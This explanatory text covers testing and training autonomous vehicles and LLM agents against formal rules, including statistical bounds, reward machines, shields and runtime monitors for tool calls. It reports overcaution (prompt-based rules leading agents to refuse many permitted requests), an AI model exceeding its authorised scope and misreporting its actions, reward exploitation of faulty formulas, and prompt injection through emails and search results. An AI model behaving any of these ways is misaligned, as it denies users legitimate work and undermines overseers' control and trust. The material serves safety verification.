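The mission's six constraints form only 15 pairs, which a person can check by hand. For a large rulebook, testers need a conflict checker like the one for SLEEC rules to find the pairs that matter.

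Zheng and colleagues also want test coverage to be measured against rules and hazards. A common alternative for neural networks is to count how many neurons the tests activate, but they cite earlier work in which activating more neurons did not necessarily reveal more faults. They recommend further tests close to the limits of a system's assumptions. For the underwater vehicle, these could include tests with ships that first appear at just under 5,000 m.

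Full coverage in this sense is a minimum. One encounter with a ship shows that the rule applied and that the vehicle obeyed it once, but it is weak evidence of how often the vehicle would fail in a thousand encounters.

### What failure-free runs establish

If a vehicle breaks a rule in a proportion p of its missions, the chance that n independent missions all pass is

(1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.001 and n = 2,995, this is 5%. So if the true violation rate were 0.1% or more, a series of about 3,000 clean missions would have at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians express this by saying that the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. A convenient approximation is that n clean runs bound the rate below 3/n:

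| To show that the rate is below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one of the runs fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same 0.1% bound. In the 500-mission example, only the 40 missions with ships count towards the violation rate in ship encounters, so the tester can conclude only that this rate is below about 7%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the tester draws them at random from the missions the vehicle will face. Three thousand runs in calm water therefore don't establish a limit on the violation rate in a storm. Runs from a falsification search don't count either, because the software chooses each scenario based on earlier results. A search that finds no violation can still increase an engineer's confidence, but this formula can't be used to calculate by how much.

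The speed rule from ARCH-COMP shows how much the distribution of test inputs matters. Ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each, all with random inputs, never broke the rule. By the formula, 15,000 clean runs bound the violation rate below 0.02%. Yet the simulated car breaks the rule whenever someone holds the accelerator down for 20 seconds, which real drivers sometimes do. The bound is correct for randomly chosen accelerator and brake settings, but it doesn't apply to the way people drive.

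Part-X, another method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, estimates the share of possible inputs that would break a rule and gives 95% confidence bounds. For the rule that a simulated F-16 must not hit the ground, it found no violation, and the published upper bound is zero. But LLM-Falsifier had found a violation of that rule in its first simulation in all ten attempts. For a rule about the gaps between five cars, Part-X itself found violations in nine attempts out of ten, yet the published bounds are still zero. The failing inputs may be a tiny share of the possible inputs, but a published bound of zero does not prove that the system cannot fail.

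### From test results to approval

An authority approving a vehicle needs to know which rule each test concerns. Traceability means recording the links between rules and tests in both directions. For the contact rule, the record would connect the sentence in the orders to the formula, the definition of "distance", the tests, and the results for a particular version of the software. If the commander changes 1,000 m to 1,500 m, testers can use the record to find which tests to repeat. They can also use it to find rules without tests and tests without a rule.

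The 3,000 clean missions are evidence only about the software version that completed them, because even a small change to the sonar software could introduce new failures. Engineers therefore repeat a fixed set of tests after each change, much as the NPS project repeats its queries on mission orders. These tests can show that known problems have not returned, but a new statistical bound requires new random runs.

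US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems (January 2023) calls for rigorous verification and validation and for realistic testing. After a change, testers must check that critical safety features still work, with automated tools where feasible. The directive also requires weapons to function as expected against adversaries who adapt. This is hard to show with random runs, because an adversary will look for situations that the tests left out.

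For civilian vehicles, the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated driving systems gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the formula above, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or roughly 3,400 years of continuous driving by one vehicle. Road tests before approval cannot provide that much evidence, so the regulation combines them with simulation, audits of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in service.

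The time or distance covered in testing doesn't measure how difficult the tests were. DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme aims to create benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of military scenarios and for how ready an autonomous system is to handle them. Adherence to the commander's intent is a central concern of the programme. Passing a hundred tests with civilians nearby shows more about a weapon than passing a thousand in an empty desert, and a common scale of difficulty would let testers quantify the difference.

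In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales, to build software that generates many variations of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible", and the announcement contained no benchmark results.

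## Using the rules in training

The formulas that testers use to find failures can also help train a vehicle's software. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. It gradually adjusts its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, to collect more reward over a whole run.

### Why the reward needs a memory

Suppose an engineer wants the underwater vehicle to search Area A and then take a sample there, and gives it one point for the sample. If the reward depends only on the current state, a vehicle that samples immediately earns the same point as one that searched first. Adding a point for searching doesn't help, because the vehicle can sample first, search afterwards and still earn both points.

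The learner will usually prefer the shortcut, because most methods discount later rewards. They maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a point is worth 0.90 after 10 steps but only 0.37 after 100.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, add the missing memory in the form of a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. A reward machine has a finite set of states U, a starting state u₀ and a set of final states F. In its simple version, it also has two functions, where σ is the set of propositions that are true at the current step:

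- δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next state of the machine.
- δᵣ(u, σ) gives the reward.

A labelling function L works out σ from what has just happened in the environment, so it does the grounding. This machine rewards "search, then sample":

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not searched (start) | the search succeeds | Searched | 0 |
| Not searched | the vehicle samples too early | Failed (final) | 0 |
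| Searched | the vehicle takes a sample | Done (final) | 1 |

After any other event, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. It resembles the monitor for the sampling rule but has an extra state for the completed sample.

The learner works with the product of the environment and the machine, whose states are pairs (s, u). If action a takes the vehicle from s to s′, the machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The machine adds no randomness, so the new pair has the same probability as the new position:

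p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a).

With 100 possible positions and two non-final machine states, the learner has 200 pairs of position and state to consider. At the sampling position, its policy can now be to leave and search if the machine is in "Not searched" and to take a sample if the machine is in "Searched".

Giving the learner access to the machine can also speed up training. After each step, software can work out what the same step would have earned in every other machine state. A vehicle that samples before searching therefore also learns that sampling after a search would have earned a point. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that such methods need less experience and produce better policies in grid worlds and in tasks with continuous movement.

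A reward machine can check whether the number of search legs is even, which LTLf cannot express. But it has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. For example, it cannot check for as many samples in Area B as in Area A unless the number of samples has a maximum.

A policy can earn the most reward without being the most likely to follow the rule. Suppose a careful route takes 100 steps and succeeds 95% of the time, while a risky route takes 50 steps and succeeds 80% of the time. If success earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35 for the careful route and 0.80 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.48 for the risky one, so the learner chooses the risky route. With γ = 1, the expected reward equals the probability of success, so the learner chooses the careful route.

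### Rules that no learner can guarantee to master

Full LTL includes rules about endless runs, and these rules need Büchi automata. Several methods pair the environment with such an automaton and reward visits to its accepting states, since an acceptable run visits them infinitely often. A discount or a similar setting keeps the total reward finite. As this setting approaches a limit, the best policy for the reward becomes the best policy for the formula.

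*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that no such method can give the usual guarantee for every formula. The guarantee is that after N steps of experience, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner has a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

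Their counterexample works like a vehicle outside a recovery dock that can try two manoeuvres. One brings it home with probability p per attempt, and the other jams it permanently with the same probability. Otherwise, the vehicle stays where it is and can try again. Repeating the right manoeuvre eventually succeeds with probability 1, while repeating the wrong one never does. Until an attempt has some effect, the learner can only guess which is which. It therefore needs at least

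N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For δ = 0.1, this is 16 attempts if p = 0.1, but 1,609 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Nobody knows p beforehand, so no fixed N is always enough.

This result applies to every formula except those whose truth is certain to be known after some fixed number of steps. "Home within 60 steps" is one of these exceptions, but F home and rules that something must always hold are not. A deadline helps because it limits how much a wrong guess can reduce the chance of success. If p is one in a million, even the right manoeuvre has only about a 0.006% chance of succeeding in 60 attempts, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. Setting a maximum length for the mission exempts all of its rules from the result.

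Yang and colleagues also ran published algorithms on the counterexample with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The experience needed to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell. The theorem concerns the worst possible environment, so a learner may still do well on F home in practice. Engineers can recover a guarantee if they know a lower bound on the environment's transition probabilities.

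### Robustness as a reward

An STL formula's robustness is a number, so it can serve directly as a reward. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compared training for robustness with training to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. In two simulated navigation tasks, training for robustness produced both higher robustness and a higher probability of success. One likely reason is that robustness distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, so the learner can improve before its first success.

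Taking the smallest or largest value over a run can remove this advantage. The robustness of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment of the run. Under the contact rule, a vehicle that is 900 m from a ship at all ten readings has a robustness of −100. If it learns to stay 1,500 m away at nine of them, its robustness is still −100, so its reward does not increase even though it has removed nine of its ten violations.

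A common remedy is to replace the smallest value with a smooth approximation that depends on all the readings:

min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ)).

The approximation is too low by at most (log n)/β. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it to time robustness and includes a proof that the resulting best policy converges to the original one as β grows. With the contact rule and margins in metres, the approximation gives these scores:

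| Distance at ten readings | Exact robustness | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 m every time | −100 | −330 | −123 |
| 900 m once, 1,500 m otherwise | −100 | −102 | −100 |
| 1,100 m every time | 100 | −130 | 77 |

The improvement from the first run to the second earns a reward with both values of β. But with β = 0.01, the run that keeps the rule throughout scores worse than the run that breaks it once. With β = 0.1, the signs are correct, but the reward for the improvement falls from 228 to 23. An engineer therefore has to choose β as carefully as the scale of the measurements, and should use exact robustness for the final test.

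Another difficulty is that the learner needs rewards before the run ends, when the run's robustness is still unknown. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses the interval of values the robustness could still take, as monitors do, and combines STL formulas with reward machines.

### Shields

A learner that relies on rewards usually has to break a rule before it learns not to. A shield blocks or replaces forbidden actions, so it can prevent violations during training as well. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield beforehand from an automaton for a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the environment as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move and find the states from which the system can stay safe forever, much as a realizability check finds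 viable states.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. After each change, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds, so the shield has to act before the tank is full. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank.

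At each step, the shield works in one of two ways:

- A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from.
- A post-posed shield lets the learner choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

The model does not need exact probabilities, but it must include everything relevant that the environment can do. If a broken valve let in 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow despite the shield, because the calculation counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the system.

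Removing the shield after training removes the guarantee. With a post-posed shield, an unsafe choice can earn a good reward because the shield replaced it with a safe action, so the learner may keep making that choice. Punishing such choices discourages them, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy could still include them. With a preemptive shield, the learner never tries unsafe actions, so it never learns what they do.

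In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine video game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about surfacing without changing how well the learner scored.

### Violations and reward with and without a shield

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tracked violations and task reward in two grid worlds. They trained the learner five times in each condition and plotted the averages as curves, without giving totals:

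| | Slippery cliff | Patrolling opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | slipping into lava | getting caught |
| Reward | 1 for the goal, −1 for lava | 1 for the goal, −1 if caught, −0.01 per step |
| Risk threshold | 0.01 or 0.001 | 0 |
| With a shield | high reward early, few violations | quickly learned to reach the goal and avoid the opponent |
| Without a shield | reasonable reward, violations throughout | low reward, steadily more captures |

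The unshielded learner on the cliff is the most informative case, because its training would seem to have gone fairly well if judged by reward alone. However, the tasks are small, and the software generated the shield's model from the same description as the environment, so the model had none of the mistakes an engineer might make when modelling a real sea.

Even with a low risk threshold, the total risk over many decisions can be high. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the system acts as safely as possible afterwards. But the learner may take another risky action at the next step. If it makes 100 decisions that each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A threshold of zero avoids this problem, but in many environments no action is completely safe.

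### Shields built from data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the accumulation of risk and the need for a known model. Its shield gives the whole run a budget, the probability of violation that the engineer will accept. The expected budget after each action must not exceed the current one. With 5% left, for example, the system may take an action that is equally likely to lead to a state with a budget of 0% or one with a budget of 10%. Each state's budget must also cover the risk that is unavoidable there.

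The model is built by sampling each action many times in a simulator and calculating a range for each transition probability. The shield then uses the worst values within these ranges. If an action causes no violations in 100 trials, a model based on the observed frequency gives it a risk of zero. But if the model has 1,000 transitions and all the ranges together must be correct with 95% confidence, the upper limit of the range for this risk is about 10%. After 20,000 trials without a violation, the limit falls to 0.05%.

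The researchers tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed the required level of safety with small or moderate numbers of samples, even where the reward was high. The robust shields met the required level wherever the software could build one, but with too little data the ranges were sometimes too wide to do so. With more data, the reward approached that of a shield with the exact model.

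The experiments measured safety in only 15 episodes per configuration and averaged the results over three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would show only that the violation rate is below about 6%, so the main support for the method is its proof. For the proof to hold, the engineer must know which transitions are possible or what the smallest transition probability is. Sampling cannot provide this information, because no number of trials rules out a rare outcome.

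### Policies that accept new formulas

A vehicle trained with a reward machine learns one task, so a new order normally requires new training. Some newer methods train a policy that takes the formula as an input and can attempt formulas that were not used in training. *DeepLTL* (2024) tests this with randomly chosen sequences of goals, such as F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ F p₃)), with combinations of places to reach and avoid, and with rules about endless runs.

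*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) breaks a formula into intermediate goals and trains the policy to reach each one while satisfying its safety constraints. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on unseen formulas in navigation tasks.

Conditions with several propositions are harder. Ten propositions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of true and false, and *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) points out that earlier methods treat each combination as a separate goal. In a later paper with the same title, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) give the policy a sequence of logical conditions taken from the formula's automaton. A policy that has learned to achieve a and to achieve b can then use both skills to achieve "a and b". The later paper reports better performance than existing approaches in several environments.

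With such a policy, a commander could change the order of the areas without retraining the vehicle. But the policy can use only the propositions it was trained on, so it could not follow a command to avoid fishing nets if "near a net" was not among them. A good average over many formulas is also weak evidence that the policy will follow a particular one. Ten possible goals form 720 ordered sequences of three. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% for every sequence would take 215,280 runs, with 299 runs per sequence and no failures.

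### Training under several traffic rules

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. A planner that maximises robustness over the next few seconds continues to overtake because it is still obeying every rule. By the time the sign comes within its planning horizon, the car may have no room to return to its lane. Reinforcement learning can help because it estimates an action's long-term consequences. The paper combines it with a rulebook, in which the overtaking rule ranks second and a rule about traffic flow ranks last.

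*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) uses traffic rules to improve a driving model already trained on human examples. For each scene, software samples several actions, predicts their short-term results and scores them under the rules that apply. The reward is the average score plus 0.05 times the proportion of rules satisfied, and a penalty discourages actions that differ from the human driver's.

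Averaging can give the wrong action a higher reward unless the scores already reflect each rule's importance. Suppose four rules apply, and each scores 1 if the car keeps it and 0 if it doesn't. Driving straight on breaks only the rule against collisions and earns 0.75 + 0.0375 = 0.7875. Swerving avoids the collision but breaks the rules on lane keeping and smooth steering, and earns 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525. The penalty may correct this if the human driver swerved. A ranked reward, in which each rule outweighs all the less important ones together, would be higher for swerving even without a human example.

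### Does training on a rule make a system comply?

Training on a formula can greatly reduce violations, but it does not show that the system follows the rule people had in mind. The learner may learn a policy that only partly satisfies the formula, especially when time or other goals also affect the reward. Better training makes some other problems worse, because a more capable learner is better at exploiting them.

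One problem is an error in the formula. The formula generated for Virginia's emergency-vehicle law only requires drivers to pull over "eventually", so a learner that loses reward for every second of delay can get more reward by blocking the ambulance for as long as the formula permits.

Errors in grounding can have the same effect. Suppose a proper search of Area A takes 60 minutes, but the software wrongly reports a successful search in 5% of short passes over one corner. If each pass takes a minute, the vehicle will trigger a false report after an average of 20 minutes. If training favors earlier rewards, the vehicle will learn to make short passes, and the reward machine will move to "Searched" without a proper search. A detector that is wrong only occasionally in normal use can therefore be wrong most of the time after training. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024)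 addresses a related problem, in which noise affects the learning of the reward machine itself.

Using the same formula for training and testing also weakens the evidence from the test. Suppose that before training, 100 of 1,000 runs break the intended rule, and the formula detects 95 of them. If training removes all the violations that the formula detects and nothing else changes, five remain. The vehicle has improved a great deal, but the test misses all five violations and reports perfect compliance. If the learner has also found new ways to exploit the formula, there could be more than five violations and the test result would be the same.

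### Keeping some evidence independent

The most direct remedy is to test with rules that played no part in training. Someone who did not write the training rules should write the test rules from the original orders and, where possible, ground them with different measurements. For the search of Area A, the reward could use the vehicle's own report, while the test calculates the sonar's coverage of the area from an external record of the vehicle's path. The ranked driving rules by Chang and colleagues could serve as test rules for a car trained on other rules. They cover safety, road markings, comfort and how predictable the car is to others, and their priorities can change with the situation.

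Two people who write rules separately can still make the same mistake. Both could leave out "always", for example, which was the most common mistake in writing formulas in the study by Greenman and colleagues. Test rules also stop being an independent check if engineers retrain the vehicle after every failure until it passes. Engineers should therefore hold back some rules and scenarios until the final test.

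Engineers can also check the reward before training and monitor the system afterwards. *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Mallozzi, 2021) combines formal checks of the reward function with monitors that enforce invariants while the system runs. Checking the reward can show that it matches the formal requirements, but not that the learner will find a good policy. A monitor can detect violations by the trained system, but if it uses the same faulty "searched" signal as the reward, it will accept the same false searches.

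Human reviewers can notice behaviour that no formula describes. They should watch some of the runs with the highest rewards, because a policy that exploits an error in the rules will often score well. A person who sees the vehicle pass over one corner 20 times will know that it has not searched the area. Reviewers cannot watch every run, so software can select the runs on which the training and test rules give different results, plus a random sample to catch errors that both sets of rules share.

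## Rules for software agents that run on language models

A software agent that runs on a language model acts through tool calls, much as an underwater vehicle acts through its motors and rudders. A tool call is a request to another program, such as "read this file", "send this email" or "run this code". The model reads the user's request and the results of earlier calls, then writes the next call. It repeats this until its output indicates that the task is finished.

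### What changes when actions are tool calls

A few measurements can describe much of a vehicle's state, but an agent's state consists mainly of its permissions and of text, including the conversation, the documents it has read and notes it keeps between sessions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes testing difficult. The agent chooses some of its own inputs while it works, so testers cannot list them in advance. A web page or email it retrieves may also contain instructions, which the model may follow as if they came from the user.

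The actions are open-ended too. A rudder has a limited range of angles, but a tool that runs code accepts any program. The mission is often a single sentence, such as "tidy up the project folder", without the goals, branches and constraints of the NPS orders.

Grounding is easier for these agents in one respect. A program can read a tool call's name and arguments exactly, so it can check "the refund is at most $42" without a sensor. Propositions about meaning, such as "this file is sensitive", remain difficult to check.

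### Writing a rule in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. Suppose an agent may write files in one directory but needs approval to write anywhere else. With invented names for the tool and the condition, the rule is:

```
rule @approve_outside_write
trigger
    WriteFile
check
    !in_authorised_directory
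enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The rule works in three steps:

1. Trigger: the agent proposes a call to WriteFile, and AgentSpec intercepts it before it runs. Other rules can start from a change of state or the end of a task.
2. Condition: AgentSpec runs `in_authorised_directory`, a Python function that someone has written for this purpose. The exclamation mark means "not". If a rule lists several conditions, it takes effect only when all of them are true.
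3. Enforcement: AgentSpec asks the user. If the user agrees, the agent writes the file, and otherwise it stops. A rule can also stop the agent without asking, run a predefined action or make the language model reconsider its plan.

The condition describes the case that needs intervention, so without the exclamation mark, the agent would need approval for every write inside the directory and could write freely anywhere else.

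The rule also covers only the WriteFile tool, so an agent that can run Python code can write a file without triggering it. A second rule could trigger when the agent runs code, but it would have to determine from the program's text where the program will write, which no software can do for every program. Wang and colleagues describe similar checks of source code as an initial safeguard. The operating system's file permissions cover both kinds of write, so they are a better basis for this limit, and the AgentSpec rule can then handle requests for approval.

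### Missed risks and false alarms

Wang and colleagues wrote rules for three kinds of agent, using descriptions of the risks in the test sets. Their results therefore show how well such rules can work when the person writing them already knows the risks.

The first agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and planned to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%), according to the sum of the published results for each category. Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of over 90%. Excluding two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the intended flaw would give such a rate (333 of 364, or 91%). Most of the remaining misses were programs with side-channel weaknesses, which leak secrets indirectly. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them (17%) harmless, so a user would have had to approve these by hand.

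The second agent controlled a simulated household robot. With the rules, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The third agent, a self-driving system, complied with the rules in all eight test scenarios.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. For the robot, 95.56% of the tasks these rules blocked were risky (precision), but the rules blocked only 70.96% of the risky tasks (recall). One rule banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

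Evaluating the conditions took less than 3 ms on average, while the code agent ran for 25.4 seconds and the robot agent for 9.82 seconds. A person takes far longer than 3 ms to approve an action, so how much the directory rule slows the work depends mainly on how often it interrupts the user.

### Formal rules compared with instructions in the prompt

A simpler approach is to put the rules in the prompt, the text that the model receives with its task. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compares this with formal rules, written in LTLf, about sequences of tool calls. A monitor checks each proposed call before it runs. If the call would violate a rule, the monitor blocks it and sends the agent an explanation. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), also checks a proposed call against the calls so far,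 but while the model is still generating the proposed call.

The comparison used customer-service tasks from seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Each task had a written procedure that either permitted or forbade the customer's request. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Forbidden requests not blocked | Permitted requests not completed | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
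| No rules | 68% | 9% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 6% | 36% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 2% | 76% | 1.34 s |
| Formal rules | 2% | 10% | 0.135 s |

Instructions in the prompt stopped most forbidden requests, but the agent also refused many permitted ones. This became worse as procedures grew longer, and with ten or more constraints the agent completed only 18% of the permitted requests. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt stopped only 45% of the forbidden requests, while the formal rules still stopped 98%.

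These results probably make the formal rules look better than they are. Xiao and colleagues derived them from the benchmark's own procedures, which also determined the correct answers. The test measures how well software enforces the right rules, but not how well people or models would extract them from an ambiguous policy. Newer models may also follow prompts more reliably. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for their tool.

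One of their examples shows how a mistake could enter a rule. The policy requires approval before a refund and limits the refund to $42, but the formula, as they describe it, also requires an approval to occur. A session in which the customer only asks about opening hours would therefore end in a violation. The weak version of "until", which suits the underwater vehicle's sampling rule, would avoid this.

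Even correct rules about tool calls miss harm that occurs outside those calls. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which text in emails or search results was meant to redirect the agent. Their rules reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Of the attacks the rules missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, for example because the harm was in the agent's written answer. The other 18% used calls whose arguments were legitimate values.

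Formal rules can also give trivial violations too much weight. In another set of customer-service tasks, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn in 97–99% of its otherwise successful runs. Unless the rules have priorities, each of these violations counts as much as an unauthorised refund.

### Contracts that promise a probability

A language model may respond differently each time it receives the same request, so a promise that it will never break a rule is often unrealistic. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, defines contracts that promise compliance with a stated probability. They separate hard rules, such as a spending limit, from soft ones, such as a professional tone. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters p, δ and k over a session of fixed length if both of these conditions hold:

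- With probability at least p, the agent keeps every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Suppose there are ten soft rules, p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The agent may break one soft rule at any time. If it breaks two or more at once, it has three steps to get back to one or none. At least 95% of sessions must meet this condition, and at least 95% must have no hard violations.

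The probability applies to whole sessions, so small risks add up, as they do with shields. With an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps, an agent has only about a 37% chance of complying throughout. Bhardwaj calculates that if the agent repairs 95% of its violations in time, the chance of acceptable behaviour rises to at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%.

However, the first percentage is the chance that the agent commits no violations, and the second is the chance that it repairs every violation. An agent can follow a rude reply with a polite one, but it may be unable to recover a payment. For hard rules, the figure is still 37%.

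Testing a claim about hard rules requires counting whole sessions instead of steps. By the earlier formula for failure-free runs, 299 random sessions without a violation support p = 0.99 with 95% confidence. This assumes the tester fixed the number of sessions beforehand. An operator who checks the results every day and stops when they look good will accept false claims too often.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a test that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. The test works like a series of bets. In a simple version for p = 0.99, the tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.00505 after each clean session and halves it after each failure. If the agent's true compliance rate is 99% or lower, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the stake does reach 20, the tester can accept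 with 95% confidence that the rate is above 99%. This takes 595 clean sessions if there are no failures, and each failure adds about 138 to the number required. A larger bet could reach 20 after 299 clean sessions, but a single failure would reduce the stake to zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested whether agents fail independently, as many calculations for groups of agents assume. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model and at least one failed, both failed in 90.0% of cases. If a writing agent and a reviewing agent each failed in 10% of missions, both would fail in 1% of missions if their failures were independent, but in about 9.5% with a 90% overlap. The reviewer would catch very few of the writer's mistakes. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor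 made no significant further difference.

### Limits on the operating envelope and mission goals

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices to find out how much confidence those practices can justify in agents for military command and control. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices and concluded that agents weaken all of them. For example, testers often assume that a system stays the same until someone changes it, but an agent that keeps notes may behave differently a week later even if its software hasn't changed. These conclusions come from a literature review and reasoning, not from new experiments.

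They argue that narrower claims are still possible, including claims about formal rules that software checks before high-consequence actions. They recommend applying such methods to the operating envelope, meaning the limits within which an agent may act, rather than to the mission goal. Richard and colleagues give their reason briefly. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A proof needs a property that determines, for every run, whether the run is acceptable.
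2. A goal in ordinary language is usually less specific. Several properties fit the same sentence but disagree about some runs.
3. Proving one of these properties therefore does not show that the agent achieves what the commander meant.
4. A limit such as "this kind of action needs prior authorisation" can be specific enough to prove or enforce, and nobody has to list everything the agent might do.

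One of their scenarios provides a test. An agent reassigns military units as circumstances change. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas, and also reassigning the unit that screens (protects) the main force an hour before that force is committed. Both are calls to reassign a unit, but the second leaves the main force exposed. The following statements are possible instructions for this agent:

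| Statement | Kind | Can software decide whether a run complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Support the main force | goal | no, because "support" has no definition |
| Move the maintenance unit to its new area by 18:00 | goal | yes, from the unit's position and a clock |
| Get approval before reassigning a unit that screens the main force | limit | yes, from the calls, the approvals and a list of screening units |
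| Do not leave the main force exposed | limit | no, because "exposed" has no definition |

The third statement stops the dangerous reassignment if the list of units is up to date. This supports the recommendation, but the second and fourth statements show that the argument is about how specific a statement is, since some goals are precise and some limits are vague. Limits often suit formal methods better than goals do because they can refer to single actions that software can observe.

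Limits alone are not enough, since an agent that never reassigns anyone would obey the third statement and could still fail its mission. Limits also don't show why an agent acts. In another scenario, an agent changes its priorities either because of new intelligence or because it has misunderstood the commander's intent. If both lead to the same calls, a rule about calls must treat them the same way. It can require approval for both, but the commander still has to judge which change is right.

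*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a contract format that supports this separation. A contract lists acceptable outcomes, which can include declining the task or passing it to someone else. It can also refer to a separate operating envelope with its own version number. Several contracts can share an envelope, so an organisation can tighten a limit without rewriting each task's acceptable outcomes.

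### Authorised scope in practice

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised scope without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it work through obstacles. Formal rules can solve part of this problem by listing the directories, services and spending that a task permits. The user still has to decide what belongs on the list and how to handle useful steps that nobody anticipated. A monitor should enforce the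 list by checking the tool calls themselves, because the agent's report may omit some of them.
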